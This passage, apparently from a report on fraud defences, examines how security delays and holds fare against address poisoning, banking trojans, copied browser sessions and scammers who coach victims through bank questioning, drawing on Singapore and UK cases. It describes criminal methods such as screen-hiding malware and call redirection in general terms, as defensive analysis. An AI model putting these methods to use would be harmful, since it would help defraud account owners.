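About one poisoning transfer in 10,000 succeeded on Ethereum, but attackers often poison the same person repeatedly, and about one targeted address in 890 paid an attacker. Most of the large attack groups made a profit, while smaller ones sometimes lost money. Tsuchiya and colleagues also found that victims were more likely to choose a lookalike address if it resembled the real one more closely or appeared in their history before other lookalikes.

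Their total of $83.8 million is a lower bound because they counted only payments in a few stablecoins. In *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included ether and 100 leading tokens, and found 4,209 payments to attackers worth $166.3 million between November 2022 and May 2025. The two studies overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Two mistaken payments, of about $70 million and $20 million, make up more than half of the newer total.

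Before the $70 million payment, the payer sent 0.05 ether to the correct address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, the attacker had put a lookalike address with the same first four and last six characters in the payer's history. About an hour later, the payer sent the lookalike 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, a token that tracks bitcoin's price. A test payment confirms only the address that received it, so it doesn't help if the payer then copies a different address for the real payment.

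Poisoning became much cheaper after Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade cut fees sixfold in December 2025, according to The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026). Coin Metrics' *Ethereum's Post‑Fusaka Activity Surge* (2026) estimates that tiny stablecoin transfers rose from 3–5% of Ethereum's transactions to 10–15%. One address sent nearly three million of them to over a million recipients, spending about $5,175 in stablecoins plus fees. These are counts of tiny transfers, not thefts, and some of the transfers may have had other purposes.

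The older figures suggest why fees matter so much. At $1 per attempt and one success in 10,000, each success costs the attacker about $10,000, so the attack is profitable only because a few victims send very large sums. At a sixth of the price per attempt, each success would cost about $1,700, which the median payment of $2,160 would cover. Competition among attackers could lower the success rate, but they would still have reason to target people with much less money.

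An approved-address list is a good defence here, though it is weak against a thief who adds their own address to it. The owner only has to get the address right once, and can then choose the saved entry instead of copying from the transaction history. But if the owner copies a lookalike into the list, a 24-hour delay will probably not help, because the alert will be about an address they meant to add, and its first and last characters will look right.

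### Letting trust expire, and checking again

One defence against payees set up in advance is to remove those that go unused. HSBC told a customer that it deletes a payee's details after 13 months without a payment (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 6005489*). WeTravel, a payment platform for travel businesses, removes bank accounts that have received no payout for 365 days (*Why was my Wire Transfer Account removed*). The exchange OKX (2024) lets customers verify an address for 30 days, and the verification lapses if they make no withdrawal to it in that time.

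Expiry removes forgotten entries, but it's a weak defence against a thief who waits only a few weeks. HSBC's rule would leave an unused payee in place for more than a year. OKX's limit is better, but each withdrawal keeps the address verified, so a thief could prevent expiry by making a small withdrawal every few weeks. OKX also lets customers verify an address permanently.

Expiry also inconveniences honest customers. The HSBC customer had already placed an order with a retailer when he found that its details had gone. He had to get them from the bank's staff by webchat, and HSBC paid him £50 because the first person he spoke to hadn't provided them. Customers who repeatedly re-add the same payees also get more new-payee alerts, which may make them less attentive to the alerts.

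Checking again before a large payment goes out seems more promising. Singapore's 24-hour hold on large outflows comes close to this, because it applies no matter how long ago the payee was added. According to Revolut's *Failed crypto withdrawals*, its automated checks can block an address even if the customer has successfully withdrawn to it before. That helps if Revolut has learned something bad about the address, but not if the thief's address has yet to raise suspicion.

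A second check could prevent many more thefts. Suppose that 60% of owners would stop a theft after an alert about a new payee, and 95% would do so after an alert about a large payment on hold. Then 40% of prepared thefts would succeed with only the first alert, but only 2% would succeed with both if the owner's two responses were independent. The real figure would be higher than 2%, because a thief who can delete one email can probably delete the other.

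The bank also has to decide what counts as a large payment. A fixed threshold is simple, but a thief can stay just below it. The bank could instead hold any payment more than five times the largest earlier payment to the same payee. A thief who begins with £50 would then have to send £250, £1,250 and £6,250 before sending £20,000 without a hold. The thief could do all of this in one afternoon, so the bank should count an earlier payment only after, say, 30 days without a complaint. The £20,000 would then have to wait until day 120, and the owner would have had four earlier payments to notice. An owner who noticed only just before the £20,000 was sent would still have lost £7,800, and honest customers would face a hold on their first big payment to a builder they had previously paid only small amounts.

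## How do attackers use the owner's own device or usual location?

The owner may have logged in to the account from the same phone for years, so a thief who can act through that phone gets trusted status immediately, while a new payee needs weeks to build up a history.

Institutions have good reason to trust familiar devices because criminals mostly try stolen passwords on their own phones and computers, while honest customers tend to use the same one or two devices every day. A delay that applies only to new devices therefore slows many thieves and bothers honest customers only when they replace a phone. Likewise, a login from the customer's home is less suspicious than one from a city the customer has never visited.

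The exemption is based on the assumption that whoever is using the owner's phone is the owner. That assumption is false in on-device fraud, where a criminal uses malware or remote access to work through the victim's phone or computer. The first of the five conditions then fails, because a wait triggered by a new device never starts.

### Banking trojans and remote-access tools

A banking trojan is malicious software disguised as a useful app. On Android phones, it typically asks for accessibility permissions, which let software read the screen and press buttons for disabled people. With those permissions, the trojan can record what the victim types, cover the real banking app with a fake login page, and let a criminal operate the phone remotely. When the criminal opens the real app and makes a payment, the bank sees the owner's phone and the correct token, often on the owner's home internet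 connection.

The Italian security company Cleafy described one such trojan, Klopatra, in 2025. It had infected more than 3,000 phones, mostly in Spain and Italy. Its operators preferred to work at night, while the owner slept. They waited until the phone was charging with its screen off, then kept the display black while they made transfers. Without a hold, these transfers can go through before the owner wakes up, when it is too late to cancel them. A 24-hour hold gives the owner time to cancel them in the morning.

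Banks also look at how a customer types, since software that fills in a form in a fraction of a second is easy to spot. ThreatFabric, a Dutch security company, reported in 2025 that the Herodotus trojan enters text one character at a time, with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds. That might fool a check that looks only at speed, but a system that has learned how the particular customer types has a better chance of detecting the trojan.

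Criminals can make this software by adapting a ready-made kit. In 2026 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency analysed two malicious Android apps from a campaign impersonating a local business. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), the agency judged that the criminals had probably made small changes to such a kit.

Remote-access tools give a criminal similar control without a trojan. These are often ordinary programs that IT staff use to fix a colleague's computer. The criminal poses as a bank or technical support worker and persuades the victim to install one. The victim may see the cursor moving, so the criminal needs a story to explain it. Trojans can hide what they are doing, and some can redirect calls the victim makes to the bank.

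### The Singapore malware wave of 2023

In April 2023, Singapore police reported at least 113 victims and S$445,000 in losses from this kind of fraud since March. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Resurgence Of Phishing Scams Involving Malware* (2023) explains that victims answered social media advertisements for home cleaning, pet grooming or durians, and the seller asked them to install an Android app from outside the official store. The app sent victims to a fake bank login page, then passed their login details and text-message codes to the criminals.

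The Star's *RM34.26mil lost in SG malware scam where victims' banking credentials stolen* (2023) reports that the sellers asked for a deposit of only S$5. The full-year total for 2023 comes from Fintech News Singapore's *Suspects Extradited from Malaysia in S$34.1 Million Malware Scam Probe* (2024). The 2024 figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*.

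| Period | Malware scam cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Over 750 | At least S$10 million |
| All of 2023 | At least 1,899 | Over S$34.1 million |
| All of 2024 | 289 | S$129.1 million (about S$4.1 million without one cryptocurrency theft) |
| All of 2025 | At most 917 | At most S$35.3 million |
| First half of 2026 | At most 353 | At most S$9.6 million |

The last two rows are upper limits. Malware scams were not among the ten most common or five costliest scam types in the 2026 brief or the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, so they can't have exceeded the lowest entry on either list. The 2025 brief also reports that malware losses fell significantly that year.

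One case inflated the 2024 loss figure. The victim lost about S$125 million in cryptocurrency after following links to a fake job interview and running a malicious script on his laptop. Losses in the other 288 cases averaged about S$14,000, down from S$18,000 in 2023.

Almost all the phone malware was on Android. Police received about 2,000 reports from January 2022 to November 2023 and had not yet detected a case on an iPhone, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Questions on Number of Internet Banking Scams* (2024).

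### What brought the wave down?

OCBC acted early, updating its app in August 2023 to block access when it detected signs of malware on the phone. The bank said no customer using the updated version had reported a malware loss since 5 August, according to Retail Banker International. The block also kept criminals out of OCBC's website, because logging in required either a separate hardware token or the digital token inside the app.

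Other major banks took similar steps. They could block the app or phone the customer before a suspicious transaction went through, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Major retail banks in Singapore have enhanced their security measures* (2023). Each bank designed its own version, partly so that one trick wouldn't work against all of them. The association's director warned that the measures would not be foolproof.

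The timing suggests that these checks helped. A minister told Parliament that cases had fallen significantly by the end of 2023, after banks began blocking their apps on infected phones (Leader of the Opposition, *Update on Implementation of Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams*, 2024). The second half of the year was still worse than the first overall, with roughly 1,150 victims and S$24 million in losses.

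Two other measures may have helped keep the numbers low, but they came too late to explain that first fall. Google began automatically blocking risky app installations in Singapore in February 2024, and had stopped 1.6 million attempts on 370,000 devices by December. In June 2024, police in Malaysia arrested two men suspected of running servers that infected and controlled victims' phones. Public warnings had been running since at least April 2023, so the first fall can't be attributed entirely to the banks.

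The criminals adapted too. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On The Prevalence Of Malware Scams Affecting Android Users* (2025) describes victims who, at the scammer's request, turned off Google's malware protection and installed other software that helped the scammer get past the banks' checks. Police recorded at least 128 malware scam cases and S$2.4 million in losses between February and mid-April 2025, with cases occurring at about twice the 2024 rate. Smaller campaigns continued in 2026. Chen's *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months* (2026) reports at least eight cases since April targeting older people, with losses of at least S$69,000.

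### Did these thefts escape the wait for a new token?

Official statements show that criminals used the victims' own phones to move at least some of the money. In April 2023, the Singapore Police Force said that criminals had made unauthorised transactions in the banking app on victims' Android phones. That September, a senior police officer said malware had taken control of victims' phones, letting criminals get into bank accounts and empty them.

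According to the finance minister's statement, published by Finextra, the wait introduced after the OCBC thefts applies to a new mobile device. Police describe it as an obstacle to a scammer who tries to set up the token on "his own device". A criminal operating the banking app on the victim's phone is in a different situation, because that phone already has a working token and the criminal doesn't need to set up another.

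These statements imply that the malware avoided the wait, although none includes that claim directly. The 12-hour minimum had been in place since early 2022, yet criminals still stole more than S$34 million in 2023.

It is not known how much of that money criminals took by avoiding the wait this way. The malware also forwarded text-message codes, which criminals could use elsewhere. In the 2025 cases, the Singapore Police Force found that scammers made card purchases either from the victim's phone or from their own. A card purchase may not involve a banking token at all, so some of these thefts may have avoided the wait in a different way.

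Some versions of the malware also reset the victim's phone after the theft. This probably delays the owner from seeing an alert, and it may destroy evidence. Police now ask victims not to reset an infected phone before reporting the crime, because doing so could hinder the investigation.

In June 2023, scammers also used this method to steal retirement savings from the Central Provident Fund (CPF), Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. Police received at least two reports, with losses of at least S$99,800. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Emergence Of Scams Involving Malware That Infects Android Devices* (2023) says the scammers first withdrew the savings to the victim's own bank account, then used the victim's banking app to transfer the money out.

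That first transfer is hard to recognise as theft because the money goes to its owner. The CPF Board now imposes a 12-hour wait on changes to a member's registered bank account, but the wait wouldn't start if a thief used the account already on file. The board's September 2024 cut in the maximum daily limit for online withdrawals, from S$200,000 to S$50,000, is more useful here because it restricts a thief on any device.

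Victims also had less protection afterwards. The Shared Responsibility Framework can make banks liable for phishing losses but does not cover malware scams. According to Baker McKenzie, when the authorities proposed the framework, they considered such scams relatively new and the defences still in development.

### Copying a trusted device

A criminal who can't control the owner's device may be able to imitate it. Many websites recognise a returning customer by a session cookie, a small file that the browser keeps after login. A thief who copies a valid cookie may enter the account without a password or one-time code. Websites also recognise a browser by its "fingerprint", a combination of details such as its version, language, fonts and screen size.

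Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace, gave buyers a victim's cookies, digital fingerprint and saved passwords, plus a special browser that imitated the victim's. According to Europol, this let them log in without setting off checks for a new location, browser or operating system, and prices started at $0.70 per victim. The US Justice Department said the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers since 2018, including over 80 million sets of login details. Police forces led by the FBI and the Dutch police took it down in April 2023.

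The login also has to come from a plausible place. Criminals can arrange this with a residential proxy, which routes their traffic through somebody else's home internet connection. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced the takedown of 911 S5, a network of infected home computers with more than 19 million IP addresses. Customers could pick an address by location, and prosecutors said criminals used the service to get past banks' fraud detection.

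Criminals paid for these disguises on a large scale, but it's less clear how often the disguises defeated a security delay, because most of the evidence concerns checks at login. A copied browser also does little against a bank that asks the customer to approve each login on a phone that holds a secret key, because the thief then needs the phone or control of it. Singapore's major banks have moved toward this by dropping one-time passwords at login for customers with a digital token. An AI agent working in its user's logged-in session doesn't need to copy anything.

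### When a familiar place removes the delay

Apple's Stolen Device Protection for the iPhone explicitly ties a security delay to location. Apple introduced it in January 2024, after reports of thieves who watched people type their passcodes in bars and then stole their phones. The passcode had been enough to change the owner's Apple account password and lock the owner out. With the feature on, anyone changing that password away from a familiar place must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass another scan.

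Under the standard setting, the wait doesn't apply in places the phone recognises as familiar, such as home or work. This saves the owner an hour at home, but it also helps a housemate, colleague or burglar who knows the passcode. Soon after the launch, commentators pointed out that a bar the owner often visits might also count as familiar, and a thief might be watching the owner there.

This abuse is a prediction based on how the feature works. No well-documented theft seems to have depended on the exemption, although few victims would know whether theirs did. Owners can remove the risk by choosing the setting that requires the delay everywhere. They would then have to wait an hour to make a change they rarely need, which seems worthwhile for most people.

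### Is malware already giving way to stolen phones?

Some recent British data suggests that criminals are using malware less. BioCatch, which sells software that analyses how people behave in banking apps, contributed figures from nine financial institutions with over 100 million accounts to a foreword in UK Finance's 2026 report. Malware and remote-access fraud declined in 2025, while fraud with stolen devices rose 112%. Attempted scams rose 62%, which BioCatch attributes to more manipulation of victims.

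This is evidence that banking trojans are not taking over, and it fits the fall in Singapore. BioCatch has a commercial reason to emphasise human behaviour, which its products analyse, but it also sells tools that detect malware and remote access, so it has no obvious reason to play those down.

More importantly, the foreword doesn't give the size of the decline or the number of cases of any type. For example, if stolen-device cases rose from 1,000 to 2,120 while malware cases fell from 20,000 to 15,000, malware would still be about seven times as common.

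The rise in stolen-device fraud also supports part of the case against exempting familiar devices. A thief who steals a phone and knows its passcode controls a trusted device, just as a criminal using a trojan does, so a delay that applies only to new devices stops neither. But people usually notice a missing phone quickly, which gives the thief less time than a criminal using an undetected trojan. Delaying large payments by even a few hours could therefore be very effective against phone thieves, if the delay covers familiar devices and the owner can reach the bank without the phone.

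### Delaying the action instead of the device

Banks can close this gap by making the wait depend on what someone is trying to do, as DBS does with its 12-hour wait on new recipients and higher transfer limits. Such waits also give the authorities more time to spot suspicious activity, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2025 on Working Together to Fight Scams* (2025). The extra time is particularly important in on-device fraud, because the owner may not know about the request.

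Delaying every request, including those from the owner's usual phone, makes more honest customers wait. Suppose a bank receives a million requests a year for higher transfer limits, including 60 from thieves using their own phones and 40 from thieves using the owner's. If 5% of honest requests come from new phones, delaying only requests from new phones holds up about 50,000 honest requests and 60 from thieves. Delaying every request also holds up the other 40 from thieves, but it adds another 950,000 honest requests, or about 24,000 for each additional theft delayed.

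These numbers are invented, and they would change as thieves adapted. If the wait for new devices led thieves to use owners' phones for 90 of the 100 thefts, the number of delays to honest customers per extra theft would fall to about 11,000. The bank could reduce that number further by delaying only large increases.

Customers have complained about Singapore's 24-hour hold on large outflows, which also applies on familiar phones. One asked banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts elsewhere. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that scammers sometimes move money between a customer's own accounts before taking it, as the CPF thieves did. They added that a bank can't confirm who owns an account at another institution. They advised customers to plan large transfers ahead, which is reasonable for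 a house deposit but doesn't help much in an emergency.

Some banks limit the inconvenience by letting customers choose which money to protect. Singapore's Money Lock feature blocks online access to savings that the customer sets aside. By the end of 2025, at least 479,000 customers had locked up almost S$44 billion, or roughly S$92,000 each. At most banks, customers must visit a branch or cash machine to unlock the money. Trust Bank, a digital bank, instead asks them to tap a physical card on the phone, enter a six-digit code and wait 12 hours (Siew, 2025, *As scams rise in Singapore, Trust Bank makes it harder to transfer*). A criminal controlling the phone from abroad can't tap the card but might persuade the owner to do it.

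Hardware tokens, which generate codes on a separate device, resist malware on the phone, but scammers have often tricked people into sharing the codes, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Hardware Tokens* (2023).

A delay still relies on the owner seeing an alert, which a trojan that controls the phone may be able to hide, so the bank should also send the alert somewhere else. The CPF Board introduced a good version of this in February 2026. Members can name up to two trusted people who receive copies of important transaction notices but can't see or use the account. A thief who controls the member's phone would still have to hide the warning on the trusted people's phones.

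## What happens when the fraudster calls the victim during the hold?

A fraudster who is already talking to the account owner can explain away the bank's warning, whereas a thief who works through the owner's phone has to keep the owner from seeing it. The caller typically claims to work for the bank's fraud department and says that criminals are attacking the account. A real alert about a suspicious payment then seems to confirm the story, and a hold looks like proof that the bank is protecting the customer.

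Texts and emails can make the caller more believable. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5468644*, a Bank of Scotland customer was on the phone to a supposed fraud team when he noticed a text and an email that also seemed to come from the team. The caller then asked him about two "suspicious" payments.

Fraudsters can also exploit the owner's wish to stop a theft. In *Small business owner loses $15,000 to fraudulent bank call*, Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann (2026) report on an American who thought he was locking his account while the scammer was emptying it.

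The call can help the fraudster in either kind of fraud. In an account takeover, the thief has already requested the payment and needs the owner not to cancel it. In APP fraud, the owner makes the payment and then has to satisfy the bank's questions. Either way, the owner could cancel but sees no reason to, so the third of the five conditions fails. Any trusted go-between could cause the same failure, including an AI agent that relays the bank's messages.

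A fraudster can keep a victim occupied for hours. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *Vishing attack on complainant leads to loss of funds* describes a fraudster who occupied a woman for most of a day in January 2021 and told her not to contact anyone or use her mobile phone. A hold of a few hours could have expired before she spoke to anyone else. A 24-hour hold is harder to cover with one call, but the fraudster can call back and can tell the victim to keep the matter secret overnight.

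### Four conversations with the bank

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5892698* describes how the Co-operative Bank stepped in when a fraudster targeted a man over 80, referred to as Mr A. In July 2024, a caller who claimed to be investigating fraud inside the bank asked Mr A to send money from his account to trap the suspect and promised he would get it back.

Co-op held both of his payments, £9,633 on 29 July and £2,380 the next day, and spoke to him four times about them. Each time he said he was paying a builder. The adviser always asked whether anyone had coached him or told him to lie, and gave the example of a caller from the bank or police telling him to move his money somewhere safe. He said no, although the example was close to his real situation and the scammer was on the line coaching him.

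Mr A gave a detailed cover story about the work, how he had found the builder, how he had received the invoices and why there were two payments. During one call, an adviser asked about the invoice and the line cut off. The ombudsman suspects that the scammer ended the call to prepare Mr A for the question. It would have sounded like a dropped call to the adviser, and Mr A answered persuasively when he rang back.

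Co-op also applied a 24-hour delay to at least one payment. Mr A asked for the money to be sent immediately because he wanted to pay his bills, and the bank seems to have agreed. A delay that customers can waive is weak protection, because a fraudster on the phone can tell them to waive it. OCBC's early release at a cash machine has a related weakness, because it requires a card and PIN, which a tricked account owner has.

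Mr A realised what had happened when the money didn't come back. By then most of it had left the receiving account. Co-op refused a refund under the voluntary industry code that applied at the time, and the ombudsman agreed, so he bore almost all of the £12,013 loss.

The victim argued that a longer delay would have given him time to think. The ombudsman doubted it, because the victim had almost 24 hours between the two payments and still made the second. The caller had also told him not to discuss the matter with anyone. This is decent evidence that a day's wait alone wouldn't have saved him. But a bank could use a longer wait to check the cover story, for example by asking to see the invoice or ringing the builder.

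The ombudsman reached a similar view of an HSBC customer in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5706839*. The customer had been willing to give false information to get his payments through, and the ombudsman had too little evidence that the customer would have answered further questions honestly.

### How much is a convincing answer worth?

Suppose 10% of the payments a bank holds for questioning are scams. Suppose also 95% of honest customers give a convincing explanation, but only 10% of victims do if the fraudster hasn't coached them. If the bank releases every payment with a convincing explanation, about 1.2% of the released payments will be scams.

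If coaching raises the victims' success rate to 60%, that share rises to about 6.6%. If coached victims are as convincing as honest customers, it stays at 10%, and the bank learns nothing from the questions.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why banks need evidence that doesn't come from the customer. UK Finance describes Scams Signal, which gives banks real-time information from mobile networks. If a bank could see that a customer was on a long call to an unfamiliar number while making a large payment, it would have a warning sign even if the customer gave a convincing cover story.

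### A caller listening in the branch

Branch staff can also separate the customer from the caller. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6127344* shows why that could matter.

On 9 September 2025 a man claiming to be investigating corrupt staff at Santander rang the husband of a customer, Mrs S. He said the couple's accounts were at risk and that he needed their help to catch the criminals. He told Mrs S to withdraw £5,000 in cash, supposedly so investigators could check the notes for fingerprints.

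The couple went to the branch the next day, with the caller listening on the husband's phone. Mrs S said the money was for a holiday in Europe. The ombudsman thought the cashier probably read her the bank's scam warnings but asked few detailed questions. Mrs S's largest payment in the previous year had been under £2,000.

The caller then sent her to a currency bureau to buy euros with her credit card. The bureau refused because her identity card had expired, and she became suspicious when the caller abruptly turned back to her husband's accounts. But she already had the £5,000, and her husband persuaded her to hand it over against her own judgement. The bureau's refusal had nothing to do with fraud, but it may have done more to raise her doubts than the bank's warnings, although the ombudsman thought the warnings might have helped too.

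The ombudsman concluded that better questions would probably have stopped the theft. Staff could have asked Mrs S when she was travelling and why she needed so much cash, in pounds, for a trip to Europe. If her answers were hesitant, a senior colleague should have spoken to her without her husband or the phone. Santander had to refund half the loss, £2,500, plus interest. Mrs S bore the other half because she had passed on the money despite her doubts.

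The ombudsman called this a finely balanced decision, and no one can be sure what Mrs S would have said in private. She also seems to have believed the story less than Mr A did. But privacy is a plausible advantage of the branch, because Co-op's advisers could not tell who else was listening to Mr A.

### Who bears the loss now?

Neither case came under Britain's current refund rules. Mr A paid ten weeks before the rules took effect, and they don't cover cash. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund eligible APP fraud victims up to £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

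A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring a clear warning. It can't use that exception if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. Mr A would probably have a better chance of getting one today, though his false answers in four conversations might still count against him.

Refusals on these grounds are uncommon. Frontier Economics found that in the first year, banks and other payment firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been careful enough, though one firm rejected more than a quarter. Firms also told the researchers that the exception was hard to use.

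### How often do interventions fail?

Ombudsman decisions, like lawsuits, leave out the customers who cancelled in time. Raymond See of DBS's anti-scam team describes some of these customers in *To fight scams, banks and the authorities now have more control* (2025), an article by the broadcaster CNA that Nanyang Technological University republished. He said that "quite a number of customers", including some who had argued with staff, cancelled their payments during the 24-hour hold. That supports the idea of a "cognitive break", but he didn't say how many cancelled or how many let the payment go through.

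Police in Singapore have better figures for a different intervention, in which they work with banks to identify people who are being scammed and text them. The Singapore Police Force says three such operations in the first half of 2026 alerted more than 9,180 victims and prevented over S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per victim. The saving depends on an estimate of what victims would otherwise have paid, and many of them probably weren't on the phone to a scammer when the text arrived. Still, the results suggest that many victims will stop when someone outside the scam contacts them.

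To show how often holds fail, banks would have to publish the share of held payments that went through and later proved to be scams, because totals of money saved don't show this. The figures would have to allow time for late reports. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them.

Tests on volunteers would probably understate the problem. About 5,000 people took part in a 2026 exercise in Singapore that used automated calls to imitate scammers posing as officials. The exercise may be good training, but people who sign up for a simulated scam aren't under the pressure that Mr A was.

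### Britain's four-day limit

British banks had little legal room to hold a payment that a customer insisted on making. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman quotes the UK Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Philipp v Barclays* that a bank has a "strict" duty to follow a customer's payment instructions promptly. The regulations also require the money to reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day in most cases, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*.

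Those amendments, in force since 30 October 2024, allow a bank to delay a payment for longer if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must also need more time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains.

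The bank can then take up to three more business days, making four in total, but no longer than it needs to decide whether to make the payment. If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank can delay it until the end of Friday. A payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the rules cover how the bank tells the payer about the delay.

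According to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the minister responsible said the change would give banks and police more time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell". But the bank has to be suspicious before it can use the extra time, and a coached victim tries to remove that suspicion. Mr A's explanation about his builder reassured Co-op, so it would have had little basis under the new rule for holding his money for another three days.

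Asking third parties could be more useful, because the scammer may not have coached them. A bank could ask the receiving bank about the account, or ring the supposed builder on a number it found independently. The scammer could still supply an accomplice to play the builder, but that takes more preparation.

Frontier Economics' evaluation is encouraging, but it can't show whether this rule worked. In the year after the refund rules began, the monthly value of APP fraud sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system, was about 21% lower than in 2023. Payment firms had added holds and specialist staff to talk to customers about risky payments, but they had also improved monitoring and warnings. One firm that introduced holds alongside new machine-learning models and other controls said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

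The evaluation covered the refund rules and the publication of data on firms' performance. Frontier Economics excluded the payment-delay law, so the 21% fall is not an estimate of the longer delay's effect.

### Malware that redirects calls to the bank

Banks often tell customers to hang up on a suspicious caller and ring the number on their card. Some Android malware can defeat this precaution. In 2022, the security company Kaspersky described FakeCall, a trojan that imitated the apps of South Korean banks. When a victim rang the bank, the trojan could connect the call to the criminals while the screen still showed the bank's real number. Another company, Zimperium, reported in 2024 that a newer version prompted users to set it as the phone's default calling app, which gave it control over incoming and outgoing calls.

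Crocodilus, a trojan that ThreatFabric described in 2025, can add a contact to the victim's phone. ThreatFabric thought the criminals would use a name such as "Bank Support" so that their calls would appear to come from a number the victim had saved.

This kind of malware is particularly dangerous during a hold because a customer who calls the bank to check may instead reach someone posing as the bank, be reassured, and let through a payment they would otherwise have cancelled. Calling from a different phone or visiting a branch is a good defence.

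But fraudsters don't need malware to deceive people this way. In the Santander case, Mrs S's husband believed the story partly because someone had tricked him into thinking he had spoken to his own bank. The ombudsman mentioned "technology loopholes" but didn't identify the method.

### Showing that a call is genuine

Singapore's major retail banks have been introducing notices in their apps that appear when the bank calls a customer. A customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be from the bank, but sees no notice, has a reason to hang up. Customers can therefore check a call without relying on the caller's word or the number on the screen.

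A call notice in the bank's app works only if customers know that a missing notice is a warning sign. A caller can also claim to work for someone other than the customer's bank. The Singapore Police Force found that in about 94% of Singapore's government-impersonation scams in the first half of 2026, the first caller typically posed as staff of a bank, another financial firm or a telecoms company, then passed the victim to a fake Singapore official. The bank's app can't show whether a call from the police is genuine. The police plan to pilot a recognisable number prefix for their own calls later in 2026.

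The notice would also do little against the stories Mr A and Mrs S believed. Both callers said they were investigating corruption inside the bank. A customer who believes that may see a genuine call from the bank as part of the corruption.

Scam cases that began with a phone call fell 49% in Singapore, from 3,206 in the first half of 2025 to 1,631 in the first half of 2026. The notices may have contributed, but we can't tell from these figures how much they helped, because banks introduced them gradually and the authorities and telecoms companies blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in the same six months of 2026.

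### Bringing the police to the branch

Britain's Banking Protocol lets branch staff bring in the police, whom a customer may believe even if they don't believe the bank. Staff first discreetly question the customer about an unusual withdrawal or payment. If the answers worry them, a senior colleague talks to the customer somewhere quiet. If that colleague believes the customer is a fraud victim, the colleague calls the police to the branch.

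In 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, and prevented £58.8 million in losses, according to UK Finance. That is about £4,900 in prevented losses per call and one arrest for every 88 calls. In one case that April, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their branch for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van.

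These results are worthwhile, but a customer the police stop at one branch could still pay the scammer later by another route. The scheme also depends on staff noticing something wrong. Santander's cashier accepted Mrs S's holiday story, so nobody called the police.

Some people don't believe the police either. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman describes a customer whose accounts HSBC blocked in April 2025. He met the bank and police face to face but still didn't accept that he was a fraud victim. HSBC released his current account and kept the block on his savings, which was a reasonable compromise because he could use his everyday money while the larger balance stayed protected.

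### Overriding an owner who still believes the scammer

Since 1 July 2025, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act has allowed police to order banks to place this kind of block on a suspected victim's accounts. An order suspends transfers, cash machine use and credit, but the person can still get money for daily living expenses. The initial order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. If each extension also lasts 30 days, the restriction could continue for about six months.

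With a 24-hour hold, a scammer can coach the victim through one day and have them confirm or repeat the payment the next. An order prevents this because the victim's cooperation is no longer enough for the payment to go through. Six months also allows more time for relatives and police to change the victim's mind, or for the scammer to give up.

Police rarely use the power. They had issued six orders by September 2025 and 12 by 1 February 2026, all for victims who "continued to believe the scammers despite Police engagement", according to the Singapore Police Force. The total reached 18 by 30 June 2026. Singapore recorded about 34,500 scam cases in the twelve months to that date, or roughly 1,900 for every order. This suggests restraint, but we can't tell from these figures how many victims needed an order and never got one, or whether the 18 kept their money after the restrictions ended.

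The main objection is that the state stops adults from spending their own money. In the January 2025 parliamentary debate, the MP Yip Hon Weng supported the law as necessary but called it "highly intrusive" and said it "removes personal agency", NTU reports. Another MP, Gerald Giam, said it significantly changed the legal relationship between banks and their customers.

The law's defenders reply that a person acting on a lie isn't making a free choice in the usual sense. Mr A wanted to help his bank catch a criminal, and sending money to a scammer did nothing towards that. This is a good reply when police have strong evidence that the recipient is a fraudster, but much weaker when someone understands the risks of a dubious investment and wants to make it anyway. Police can also mistake one case for the other, and the person under the order may have urgent bills beyond daily living expenses.

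An appeal would help catch such mistakes. The Act lets the person appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the organisation that issued the order then still makes the final decision. Kelvin Law, a business professor at Nanyang Technological University, has proposed independent audits and a way to address wrongful delays under the anti-scam measures. Outside review would be especially useful for long extensions, when there is time to examine the evidence properly.

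Owners can avoid some of this conflict by choosing restrictions, such as Money Lock, before a scammer calls. A restriction that required a branch visit to unlock large sums would also give staff a chance to speak to the owner alone.

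## Do delays push criminals from account takeover to tricking owners into paying?

A criminal who can't get money out of a stolen account before a delay ends could ring the owner and ask for it instead, then coach the owner through any hold, as Mr A's caller did. If most thieves did this, delays would turn account takeover into APP fraud and save little money.

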